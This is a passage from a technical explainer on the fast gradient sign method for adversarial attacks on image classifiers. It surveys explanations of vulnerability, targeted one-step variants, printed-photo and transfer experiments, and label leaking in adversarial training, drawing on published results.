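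A network that averaged the copied pixels would be as robust on the large images as on the small ones, so the growth depends on what the network learns in training, not only on the number of pixels. Regularization may explain why the SVM didn't show this growth, since Tanay and Griffin note that a less regularized SVM would have had a lower error rate.

Their counterexample is a linear SVM with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. It classifies images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the SVM separates them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. The smallest L∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary changes every pixel in the right half by 0.5. This turns the right half mid-grey, so a person could not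 name the class either.

Tanay and Griffin concede that the problem is very artificial, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency. Goodfellow and colleagues made such a claim when they wrote, "Linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples." Elsewhere they wrote only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, which the counterexample does not contradict.

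It is also risky to reason from linear models to deep ones, because the same attack may fool them for different reasons. The perturbations that fool a linear model on MNIST are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the one that fooled GoogLeNet was invisible and looked like noise.

### Tilted boundaries

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes there, but it also extends beyond that part, where no training image constrains it. The boundary can tilt along directions in which real images hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data. This tilt would barely affect test accuracy, and random noise would rarely point in the right direction to cross the boundary.

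They work this out for linear classifiers. Their reference is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. When a boundary passes near the midpoint between the two averages, they measure the strength of its adversarial examples by the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with variance $v_z$ in the direction of the tilt and $v_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Tilting the boundary from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ then changes the predicted class for a fraction

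$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta\right)\right]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2}$$

of the images. With $v_\perp = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions. If the boundary turns away from the nearest-centroid boundary by the same angles, its distance from each class average shrinks to about a sixth. In their SVM experiments, weak regularization let the classifier overfit by tilting in this way, while strong regularization kept it close to the nearest-centroid boundary.

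A tilted boundary can be flat, and FGSM crosses it as easily as any other flat boundary, so the step's success can't be used to choose between tilting and the 2014 explanation. There is also evidence against tilting as a complete explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist *within* the region that real images occupy.

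### Counting the linear regions

The premise that networks are nearly linear can be tested by direct measurement. A ReLU network is exactly linear until one of its units switches between zero and a positive output, so any line segment through the input space splits into linear pieces, with a new piece wherever a unit switches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every piece. If a unit's input is $q$ at one end of the segment and $r$ at the other, with opposite signs, the unit switches at a fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of the way along. The algorithm applies this rule one layer at a time, within each piece created by the earlier layers.

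They drew a line from each test image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified, and another from the same image to a random perturbation of equal size. They reasoned that if the linear explanation held, the image and its FGSM version would lie in the same piece, but the line between them crossed many pieces. The table gives the median ratio of pieces per unit of distance along the FGSM line to pieces per unit of distance along the random line, with the middle half of the values in brackets. DiffAI is a training method that aims at provable robustness.

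| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |

On CIFAR-10, the attack direction is clearly less linear than a random one. The MNIST result is weaker, and for about a quarter of the images on the ordinary network, the attack direction is no less linear than a random one.

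Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the 2014 argument doesn't require exact linearity, because neighbouring pieces might have nearly the same slope. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the line. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the linear approximation is poor. This is strong evidence against a nearly constant gradient, but FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components, which this error doesn't measure. A gradient that grew to 3.5 times its length without changing direction would count as a 250% error and leave every sign unchanged. A few images with very small initial gradients could also inflate an average of relative errors.

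Their comparison of training methods is harder to reconcile with the claim that linearity is the cause. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had about 3.4 times as many pieces as the DiffAI network along the same kind of line, and about 1.5 times as many as the PGD-trained one. If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, the robust ones should have had more pieces. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network did have slightly more than the ordinary one. A defender of the 2014 view could reply that a constant function is linear and perfectly robust, so a robust network may be more linear because its slopes are small. That seems right, but it makes steepness the cause instead of linearity.

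### What the step needs

Discussions of FGSM often run together three claims: that the loss is exactly linear inside the box, that the gradient at the image gives a useful direction across the box, and that linearity causes the vulnerability. The region counts refute exact linearity, at least for the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested. FGSM needs only the useful direction. With $s = \mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $g$ is the input gradient at the original image, the true rise in the loss is

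$$L(x+\epsilon s) - L(x) = \int_0^{\epsilon} s^\top \nabla_x L(x+ts)\,dt .$$

The slope inside the integral starts at $\|g\|_1$ and can then vary widely, as long as the integral is large enough to change the predicted class. Suppose all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, and partway along the line 30% of them have changed sign. The slope there is 40% of what the sign of a gradient recomputed at that point would give, but still about 22 times the typical slope in a direction with random signs. FGSM can therefore work well on a function that is far from linear, even though it misses the best perturbation.

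There is good evidence that the gradient is informative at small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks in several ways, including penalties on the input gradient, one-step adversarial training and PGD training. They attacked the networks using PGD with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. Vulnerability followed the average size of the input gradient almost exactly, regardless of the training method. They concluded that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. However, their budget was only about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and the gradient can change more across the larger region that the usual budget allows.

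A recent test also supports part of the 2014 picture. If any direction that sufficiently agrees with the gradient works, adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched, for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, then for the closest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to fifty directions. The L2 distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. It also stayed small in most of the random directions they sampled between these, although they could use only samples that reached the boundary within the valid pixel range.

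However, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves more within these adversarial subspaces than within random ones, which agrees with the higher region counts along FGSM directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it.

The cause of the vulnerability is still disputed, and newer proposals suggest causes other than linearity. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes it to the high dimensionality of the sets of inputs that a network perceives as belonging to a class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere. In their toy models, changing superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they report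 only that adversarial training changes superposition, which leaves open whether superposition makes a network of that size vulnerable.

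## Targeted, least-likely-class and other one-step variants

FGSM uses its one gradient to raise the loss for the true class, and it turns that gradient into a perturbation with the sign function. An attacker can change either choice and still need only one gradient. If $Q$ is the quantity to raise and $N$ is the rule that turns a gradient into a perturbation, every one-step attack that starts at the original image has the form

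$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\, N\big(\nabla_x Q(x)\big).$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried seven such attacks on ImageNet, mainly to choose one for adversarial training. Five of them keep the sign function and differ only in $Q$. In the table, $L(x, k)$ is the network's cross-entropy loss on $x$ if class $k$ were the right answer.

| Attack | Quantity it raises | Attacked image | Needs the true label? |
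|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Loss for the true class $y$ | $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$ | Yes |
| FGSM with the predicted class | Loss for the most probable class $\hat{y}$ | $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, \hat{y}))$ | No |
| Fast entropy | Entropy $H$ of the predicted probabilities | $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x H(x))$ | No |
| Least-likely-class step ("step l.l.") | Probability of the least probable class $y_{LL}$ | $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y_{LL}))$ | No |
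| Random-class step ("step rnd.") | Probability of a randomly chosen class $r$ | $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, r))$ | No |

Untargeted FGSM gives the same perturbation with the true label as with the predicted class whenever the network classifies the clean image correctly. When the network misclassifies the clean image, using the predicted class pushes the image away from a wrong answer and may correct the mistake.

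The entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is largest when all classes are equally probable, so the fast entropy step tries to make the network less certain. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x H = -\sum_k p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)\,\nabla_x z_k ,$$

which lowers the score of every class with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and raises the others.

### Stepping towards a class

The last two rows of the table are targeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) calls an attack targeted if the attacker wants one specific class, and non-targeted if any wrong class counts as success.

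The loss for a target class $t$ is $L(x,t) = -\ln p_t$, so raising the target's probability means *lowering* this loss. With $g_t = \nabla_x L(x,t)$, the linearized problem is to make $g_t^\top \delta$ as negative as possible inside the box. The solution is the FGSM perturbation for this loss with every sign reversed:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big).$$

To first order, this lowers the loss for the target class by $\epsilon\|g_t\|_1$. The sign is negative because the attacker is decreasing the loss for a wrong class instead of increasing the loss for the correct one.

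In terms of the logits, the direction of the targeted step before taking signs is

$$-\nabla_x L(x,t) = (1-p_t)\,\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{k \ne t} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

If the network is almost certain of the true class $y$, the gradient that a targeted step follows is close to $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$. The FGSM gradient shrinks towards zero in this case, and if rounding erases its direction, a targeted step can still have a usable one.

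With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, since lowering one probability raises the other. With three or more they can differ. Take the earlier example of a cat picture with logits 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, and probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the picture has only two input values and that the network is linear. The logits change at these rates as the inputs increase:

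| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input value | 0 | 30 | −10 |
| Second input value | −20 | 0 | 10 |

The gradient of the loss for "cat" is the sum of these rates, weighted by −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Its first entry is $0.114 \times 30 - 0.042 \times 10 \approx 3.0$ and its second is $0.156 \times 20 + 0.042 \times 10 \approx 3.5$. Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both values.

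The least likely class is ship. The gradient of its loss weights the rates by 0.844, 0.114 and −0.958, which gives 13.0 and −26.5. Subtracting the signs lowers the first value and raises the second. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the results are:

| Attack | Perturbation | New logits (cat, dog, ship) | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (+0.05, +0.05) | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 |
| Step l.l. | (−0.05, +0.05) | 2, −0.5, 1 | 0.69, 0.06, 0.25 |

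FGSM changes the classification to "dog", the nearest competing class. The least-likely-class step lowers the first value, which FGSM raises, because raising it would lower the ship score. This step multiplies the probability of "ship" by six, but the classification remains "cat". Doubling $\epsilon$ to 0.1 gives logits of 1, −2 and 2, which changes the classification to "ship". In this example, a targeted step towards "dog" and the fast entropy step would both be the same as the FGSM step.

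### Choosing a target on ImageNet

An untargeted step tends to change the network's prediction to the closest competing class. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have few classes, all clearly distinct, so any error is a substantial one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and Kurakin and colleagues found it uninteresting when an attack made the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore targeted the least likely class, which for a well-trained network is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack makes the network mistake a dog for something like an airplane.

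A random target class will often also be very different from the true class, but it can be a similar one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* by choosing a target for each image by hand.

A targeted step can make a network misclassify an image without producing the target class. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an undefended Inception v3 ImageNet classifier got 78.4% of clean images right, but only 29.5% after a least-likely-class step with a budget of 16 pixel units. A less fully trained copy got 36.7% right after FGSM with the same budget. The least-likely-class step seems to do at least as much damage as FGSM, although it attacks the loss for the true class only indirectly, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) note in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. These accuracy figures count every wrong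 answer, so they do not measure how often the network chose the least likely class. Reaching the target class usually takes more steps. According to the 2018 competition report, the iterative targeted attack succeeds almost 100% of the time when it runs for long enough.

### Replacing the sign function

The two remaining attacks keep FGSM's loss and divide the gradient $g$ by its size instead of taking signs:

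$$x + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}.$$

Akhtar and Mian credit the L2 version to Miyato and colleagues and the L∞ version to Kurakin and colleagues. The L2 version is the best step under an L2 budget, as derived earlier.

In the L∞ version, the value with the largest gradient entry moves by $\epsilon$ and the others move proportionally less. Despite its name, this is not the best step for an L∞ budget, because the other values could also move by $\epsilon$. For the gradient (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.04, 0.002) and a first-order gain of 0.058, compared with 0.071 for the sign step.

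In the L2 version, $\epsilon$ is the length of the whole perturbation, so the same value gives a far smaller change than in the sign version. At $\epsilon = 16$ pixel units, the root-mean-square change to a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would be 0.03 units per value. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions after adjusting their budgets so that the root-mean-square change was about 23 units for both. At that size, which is easily visible, the L2 images fooled other ImageNet networks more often than the sign images.

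### Photographs of printed images

When an attacker can feed an image file directly into an undefended network, iterative attacks usually fool it more often than FGSM does. Kurakin and colleagues tested what happens when the network receives the image through a camera instead. They attacked Inception v3 with FGSM, the basic iterative method and an iterative version of the least-likely-class step, which repeats small steps towards the class predicted as least likely for the original image.

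Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked images side by side on an office printer, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet, and photographed the sheets with a phone. A program used the codes to straighten the photos and crop out the individual images. The researchers worked in normal indoor light and held the phone roughly straight, but they deliberately did not control the lighting, angle or distance carefully, and they did nothing to help preserve the perturbations.

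Kurakin and colleagues ran two trials of 102 images for each combination of attack and budget, one with random images and one with images that the network classified correctly when clean and misclassified with at least 80% confidence when attacked. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of images that the network got right again after photographing, among those it got right when clean and wrong when attacked. Each cell in the table gives the figure for random images first, then the figure for selected ones.

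| Budget (pixel units) | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% / 49.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% | 82.1% / 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 90.3% / 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% / 14.6% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 86.3% / 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% / 5.1% | 40.4% / 60.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% |

At every perturbation budget, FGSM images were the most likely to keep fooling the network after being printed and photographed. For random images at a budget of 16, this process reversed the ranking of the attacks. Before printing, the network correctly classified 36.3% of FGSM images, 28.4% of basic iterative images and 1.0% of least-likely-class images. On the photos, it correctly classified 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%, respectively.

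Selecting images that had fooled the network with high confidence made FGSM examples more likely to survive being printed and photographed, but made iterative examples less likely to survive. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes, which printing and photographing destroy. Another possible reason is that FGSM changes the image more, because it moves nearly every value by the full budget, while the iterative methods do not always use all of it.

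Among the selected images at a budget of 16, the network also misclassified 18% of the photos of clean images in the FGSM trial, but only 7% and 4% in the other two trials. Some FGSM images may therefore have stayed misclassified because the photo was bad, but this could explain only a small part of the gap between 5.1% and 60.0%.

Kurakin and colleagues found a similar ranking when they altered 1,000 adversarial images digitally. Changes in brightness and contrast stopped less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative images from fooling the classifier, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods.

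Whether FGSM perturbations still work in the physical world depends on the set-up. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupts most attacks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a smaller version of the print test, with six images and perturbation budgets from 2 to 16. Printing destroyed the perturbations from both plain FGSM and plain PGD. Both attacks worked when the attacker's loss accounted for printing and photographing, and in many cases they reduced accuracy to zero.

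### Transfer to a second network

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target network can make adversarial images on a substitute network and hope they transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports how often this works between two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random initial weights, with a perturbation budget of 16 pixel units. Each test used 1,000 ImageNet images.

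| Attack on the first network | Error rate on the first network | Transfer rate to the second, filtered | Error rate on the second, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The filtered rate covers only images that the substitute network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. It applies to an attacker who tests images on the substitute and sends only those that fool it. The unfiltered rate covers every image and applies to an attacker who must alter all of them and wants to cause as many errors as possible.

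FGSM is clearly ahead in the filtered count, but it leads the basic iterative method by only one percentage point in the unfiltered count, which is well within sampling error for 1,000 images. The filter discards failures on the first network, and FGSM has many more of these than the iterative methods.

The unfiltered rate has a different problem because it includes mistakes the attack did not cause. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images. If these stay misclassified under attack, FGSM newly fools the first network on about 43% of all images (65 minus 22). Of those, 56% also fool the second network, or about 24% of all images. The same estimate gives 26% for the basic iterative method and 10% for the iterative least-likely-class method. So FGSM is no better than the basic iterative method at producing images that fool both networks, but a larger share of its successes transfer.

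A stricter measure counts an error only when the true class is missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes. By this measure, FGSM has the highest error rate even without the filter, with rates of 28%, 17% and 12% for the three attacks. The paper concludes that single-step attacks are best when the attacker has no access to the network. That conclusion therefore holds for an attacker who uses the filter or needs to push the true class out of the top five, but much less clearly for one who wants any error on any image.

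The 2016 measurements leave out the *single* least-likely-class step. Tramèr and colleagues tested it between Inception v3 and its successor, Inception v4, with nearly the same budget and no filter. The table sets their results beside the unfiltered rates from 2016 for the same two kinds of network:

| Attack | From v3 to v4 | From v4 to v3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45% | 47% |
| Single least-likely-class step | 39% | 44% |
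| Basic iterative | 42% | 43% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 27% | 30% |

The comparison is rough because the networks and images differed. It suggests that aiming at an unlikely class or taking many steps does not reduce transfer much on its own, but that doing both does. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* offers the possible explanation that iterative methods overfit to the weights of the network they attack.

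The size of the change also matters. Liu and colleagues used 100 images that all five of their ImageNet networks classified correctly before the attack, so mistakes the networks already made did not affect the results. With a root-mean-square change of about 23 units, single-step and many-step attacks transferred about equally well. Networks other than the source still classified 20% of the images correctly on average after a 100-step attack, and 18% after a single L2 step. These attacks only had to cause some error. When Liu and colleagues tried existing targeted attacks, the other networks almost never chose the attacker's target class.

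Later iterative attacks designed for transfer overtook FGSM, beginning with the momentum method. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method, which steps along a running sum of past gradients. It fooled Inception v4 with 48.8% of the images it made on Inception v3, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the best gradient-based attack fooled the older network VGG-16 with 95.3% of the images it made on a ResNet-50, compared with 54.6% for FGSM.

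## Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with plain FGSM, it classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. They concluded that the perturbation revealed the true label, which FGSM uses to compute its gradient, and called the effect label leaking.

### Attacked images that are easier than clean ones

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* compared two Inception v3 networks, one trained with FGSM and the other with the least-likely-class step, which never uses the true label. During training, half the images in each batch were attacked, each with a random budget of up to 16 pixel units. After 150,000 training steps, each network was tested on 50,000 images with the same attack it had been trained on.

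| Attack in training and testing | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely-class step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At a budget of 8, FGSM raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, so it must have corrected more than half of the 23.4% of images that the network misclassified without the perturbation. The least-likely-class step lowered accuracy at every budget.

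Kurakin and colleagues say that an image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. If the second attack uses the predicted class instead, a label can leak only if the network misclassifies the clean image, because otherwise the predicted class is the true label and the two attacks are identical.

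Labels can also leak when attacked accuracy is below clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found that it leaked the labels of at most 79 of the 10,000 test images, at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Nobody had noticed the effect earlier because FGSM caused many more errors than this, so the error rate was higher on attacked images than on clean ones at all seven budgets they list, from 0.05 to 0.5.

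### How a perturbation can carry the label

A two-class example shows how a network could recover the label. For logistic regression with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the FGSM perturbation is $-\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. The weights $w$ are the same for every image, so the attack can add only two perturbations, and the label alone determines which one it adds.

Now suppose a network contains a unit that adds up the pixel values with the signs of the weights:

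$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\, x_i .$$

The attack changes each term of this sum by $-\epsilon y$, so it changes $s$ by $-\epsilon\, y\, n$. For an MNIST image with $n = 784$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the change is −196 if $y = +1$ and +196 if $y = -1$. Clipping to valid pixel values would reduce the size of the change. If $s$ lies between −75 and 75 for all clean images, a large negative value after the attack means the label is +1, and a large positive value means it is −1.

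A linear model can't take advantage of this, because its score for the positive class always falls as $s$ falls. A nonlinear network can. Suppose it predicts class +1 when the following score is positive, and −1 when it is negative:

$$f(s) = s - 4\max(0,\, s-75) + 4\max(0,\, -s-75).$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function. When $s$ is between −75 and 75, the score equals $s$, so the FGSM perturbation is the same as for the linear model. Outside that range, the score moves back toward zero, crosses it at $s = −100$ and $s = 100$, and then has the opposite sign to $s$. The table shows two images whose true label is +1.

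| Image | $s$ | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, clean | 20 | 20 | +1 (right) |
| First image, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ | −176 | 228 | +1 (right) |
| First image, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.05$ | −19 | −19 | −1 (wrong) |
| Second image, clean | −20 | −20 | −1 (wrong) |
| Second image, FGSM with the true label, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | −216 | 348 | +1 (right) |
| Second image, FGSM with the predicted label, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 176 | −228 | −1 (wrong) |

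The second image counts as a leak because the attack corrects the mistake only if it uses the true label. The first image shows that the network is not robust, because a step one-fifth as long fools it. FGSM training encourages networks like this because recognizing the perturbation lowers the training loss.

In a deep network with many classes, the input gradient varies from image to image, so the label is harder to recover. Kurakin and colleagues believed that a network could still recover it because a one-step attack transforms the image in a simple, predictable way. Their evidence was indirect, in that other one-step attacks using the true label also caused label leaking, though less strongly, and the effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took several steps.

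### Why multi-step attacks leak less

They tentatively explained the multi-step result by suggesting that iterative attacks produce more diverse and less predictable perturbations. The two-class example suggests another explanation. An attack that takes small steps from the first image lowers $s$ from 20 to about −75, where the score is lowest. If it goes any further, the new gradient points back, so the attack ends near −75 and the network misclassifies the image. FGSM computes its gradient only once, so it steps past the low point to where the network classifies the image correctly again.

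This explanation holds only if the steps are small. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with multi-step attacks at a budget of 16/255. When each step was 12/255 or larger, robust accuracy could still collapse to nearly zero, no matter how many steps the attack took.

Another measurement suggests that predictability isn't the whole explanation. If it were, FGSM perturbations for images of the same class should resemble one another more than PGD perturbations do. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared FGSM training with PGD training and found that the FGSM perturbations were less alike within a class, even though the network's predictions on the attacked images were more uniform. The two kinds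 of training produce different networks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack.

### Choosing an attack for training

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network with each of their one-step attacks and with random noise, for 90,000 steps each. They tested most of these networks with FGSM.

| Training attack | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
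| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted class | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Fast entropy | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Random-class step | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Least-likely-class step | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

Networks trained with FGSM score highest on attacked images, but label leaking inflates those scores, and their accuracy on clean images is the lowest. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended training with the random-class or least-likely-class step. They also trained networks with two attacks that normalize the gradient instead of taking its sign. These networks got only 22.5% and 25.0% of attacked images right at a budget of 16, but they were tested against the least-likely-class step, so their results are not directly comparable with the others.

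Training with the predicted class gave almost no protection. This is surprising because the attack differs from FGSM only on images that the network currently misclassifies. On these images, the attack may help the network instead of testing it. They also tend to have the largest losses and therefore strongly influence the weights, which might explain the size of the difference.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) rejects the advice and trains with true-label FGSM. It reports that FGSM does more damage than the random-class and least-likely-class steps, both to an ordinary network and to networks trained with any of the three attacks. It argues that training needs strong attacks. But an attack that is strong against an ordinary network can become weak if the network learns to recognize it.

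Later researchers often kept the true label too. He and colleagues used it in their FGSM training, and it is also used in FGSM-RS, a widely used method that takes a single FGSM step from a random point near the image.

### Testing without the true label

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label with the class the network predicts. They also mention the option of making the whole set of predicted probabilities differ as much as possible from those for the clean image.

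Using the predicted class instead of the true label stops the attack from correcting the network's mistakes by leaking the label, but it does not make the attack stronger on images that the network already classifies correctly. In the two-class example, the first image still looks robust at $\epsilon = 0.25$, although a smaller step fools the network. A test with the predicted class can therefore remove the suspicious gain over clean accuracy but still greatly overstate robustness.

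### Does accuracy above clean prove that the network learned to read labels?

In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) found that a network that had never trained on FGSM images classified them more accurately than clean images. They trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network only on clean images and images perturbed with least-likely-class steps, so no perturbation in training used the true label. The network classified 92.3% of clean test images correctly.

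| Test attack | Budget 2 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class step | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| FGSM | 86.0% | 95.2% |

At a budget of 16, the network's accuracy under FGSM was 2.9 points above its clean accuracy. It had no chance to learn which perturbation goes with which true label. It was not robust either, since an iterative attack with a budget of only 4 reduced its accuracy to 9.2%.

Na and colleagues attributed the result to a reversal of the gradient. They measured the correlation between the input gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version, using a smaller network with the same kind of training. For budgets between about 1 and 3, the average correlation was slightly negative, so a longer step in the original direction would tend to lower the loss. They also found that the gradients at FGSM and least-likely-class images were similar, which would explain why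 training against one attack affects the other. The reversal is a case of gradient masking, in which the input gradient stops pointing towards damaging perturbations that still exist. Because the average correlation was only slightly negative, it supports their explanation but doesn't show that the reversal accounts for the whole gain.

The true label still matters in this explanation because FGSM uses it to choose a direction meant to raise the loss for the true class. If the step lowers that loss instead, it makes the image easier to classify correctly. At least 4.5% of the test images (95.2 minus 90.7) must have been classified correctly under FGSM and incorrectly under the least-likely-class step. If that step counts as the attack without the label, these images meet the definition of a leak. So masking can cause leaking even if the network never learned to recognize true-label perturbations.

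*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same reversal in single-step training, where the loss on some training images fell after a step that should have raised it. A few such images appeared even before the network lost its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) links a similar loss of effectiveness, which it calls label flipping, to attacks on images that the network misclassifies when clean. If label leaking is judged by comparison with the predicted class, these are also the only images whose labels can leak.

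Accuracy on perturbed images can exceed clean accuracy even when the perturbation contains no information about the label. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with FGSM-RS until it had lost all robustness to PGD. It correctly classified 39.4% of clean images, 47.4% of FGSM images, and 52.4% of images with only the random starting noise added. Since that noise doesn't depend on the label, leaking may not explain the higher accuracy on FGSM images. The network probably handled clean images poorly because FGSM-RS trains only on perturbed ones.

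### Attacks made with random labels

He et al. tested whether the label used in an attack controls the prediction. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, occurred. Then they assigned each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation as if that label were correct, and counted how often the network predicted that label.

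An ordinary network should predict the random label less than 10% of the time, because the attack is designed to raise the loss for that label. After the collapse, the rate rose above 90% for networks trained at a budget of 16/255. Since a random label is unrelated to the picture, the network must have inferred it from the perturbation.

At 8/255, the rate reached only about 40%, even though a collapsed network at this budget classified 99.3% of ordinary FGSM images correctly, so the picture still influenced many of the network's predictions.

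He and colleagues also took one test image and gradually increased the step size, using each of the ten classes in turn as the label. Small steps lowered the probability of the chosen class, as intended, but steps close to the full budget raised it. The score in the two-class example follows the same pattern.

To find the part of the network responsible, they took a network trained at 8/255 and removed the one channel, of 64 in the first layer, whose output varied most across the FGSM images. Accuracy on FGSM images fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. This suggests that the network detected the perturbation largely through a single channel that had little effect on its clean accuracy.

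The separation was less clear in a WideResNet with only 16 channels in its first layer. Removing one channel cut FGSM accuracy from 99.5% to 7.1% but also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* adds that label information in the perturbation for one image can carry over to others and proposes a training method that removes it.

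## Why one step is weaker than many

FGSM computes its gradient at the original image and then moves the full distance allowed, although the gradient can change along the way. A multi-step attack recomputes the gradient after each small move. How much this helps depends on how far the loss departs from its linear approximation within the allowed distance.

### The local linearity error

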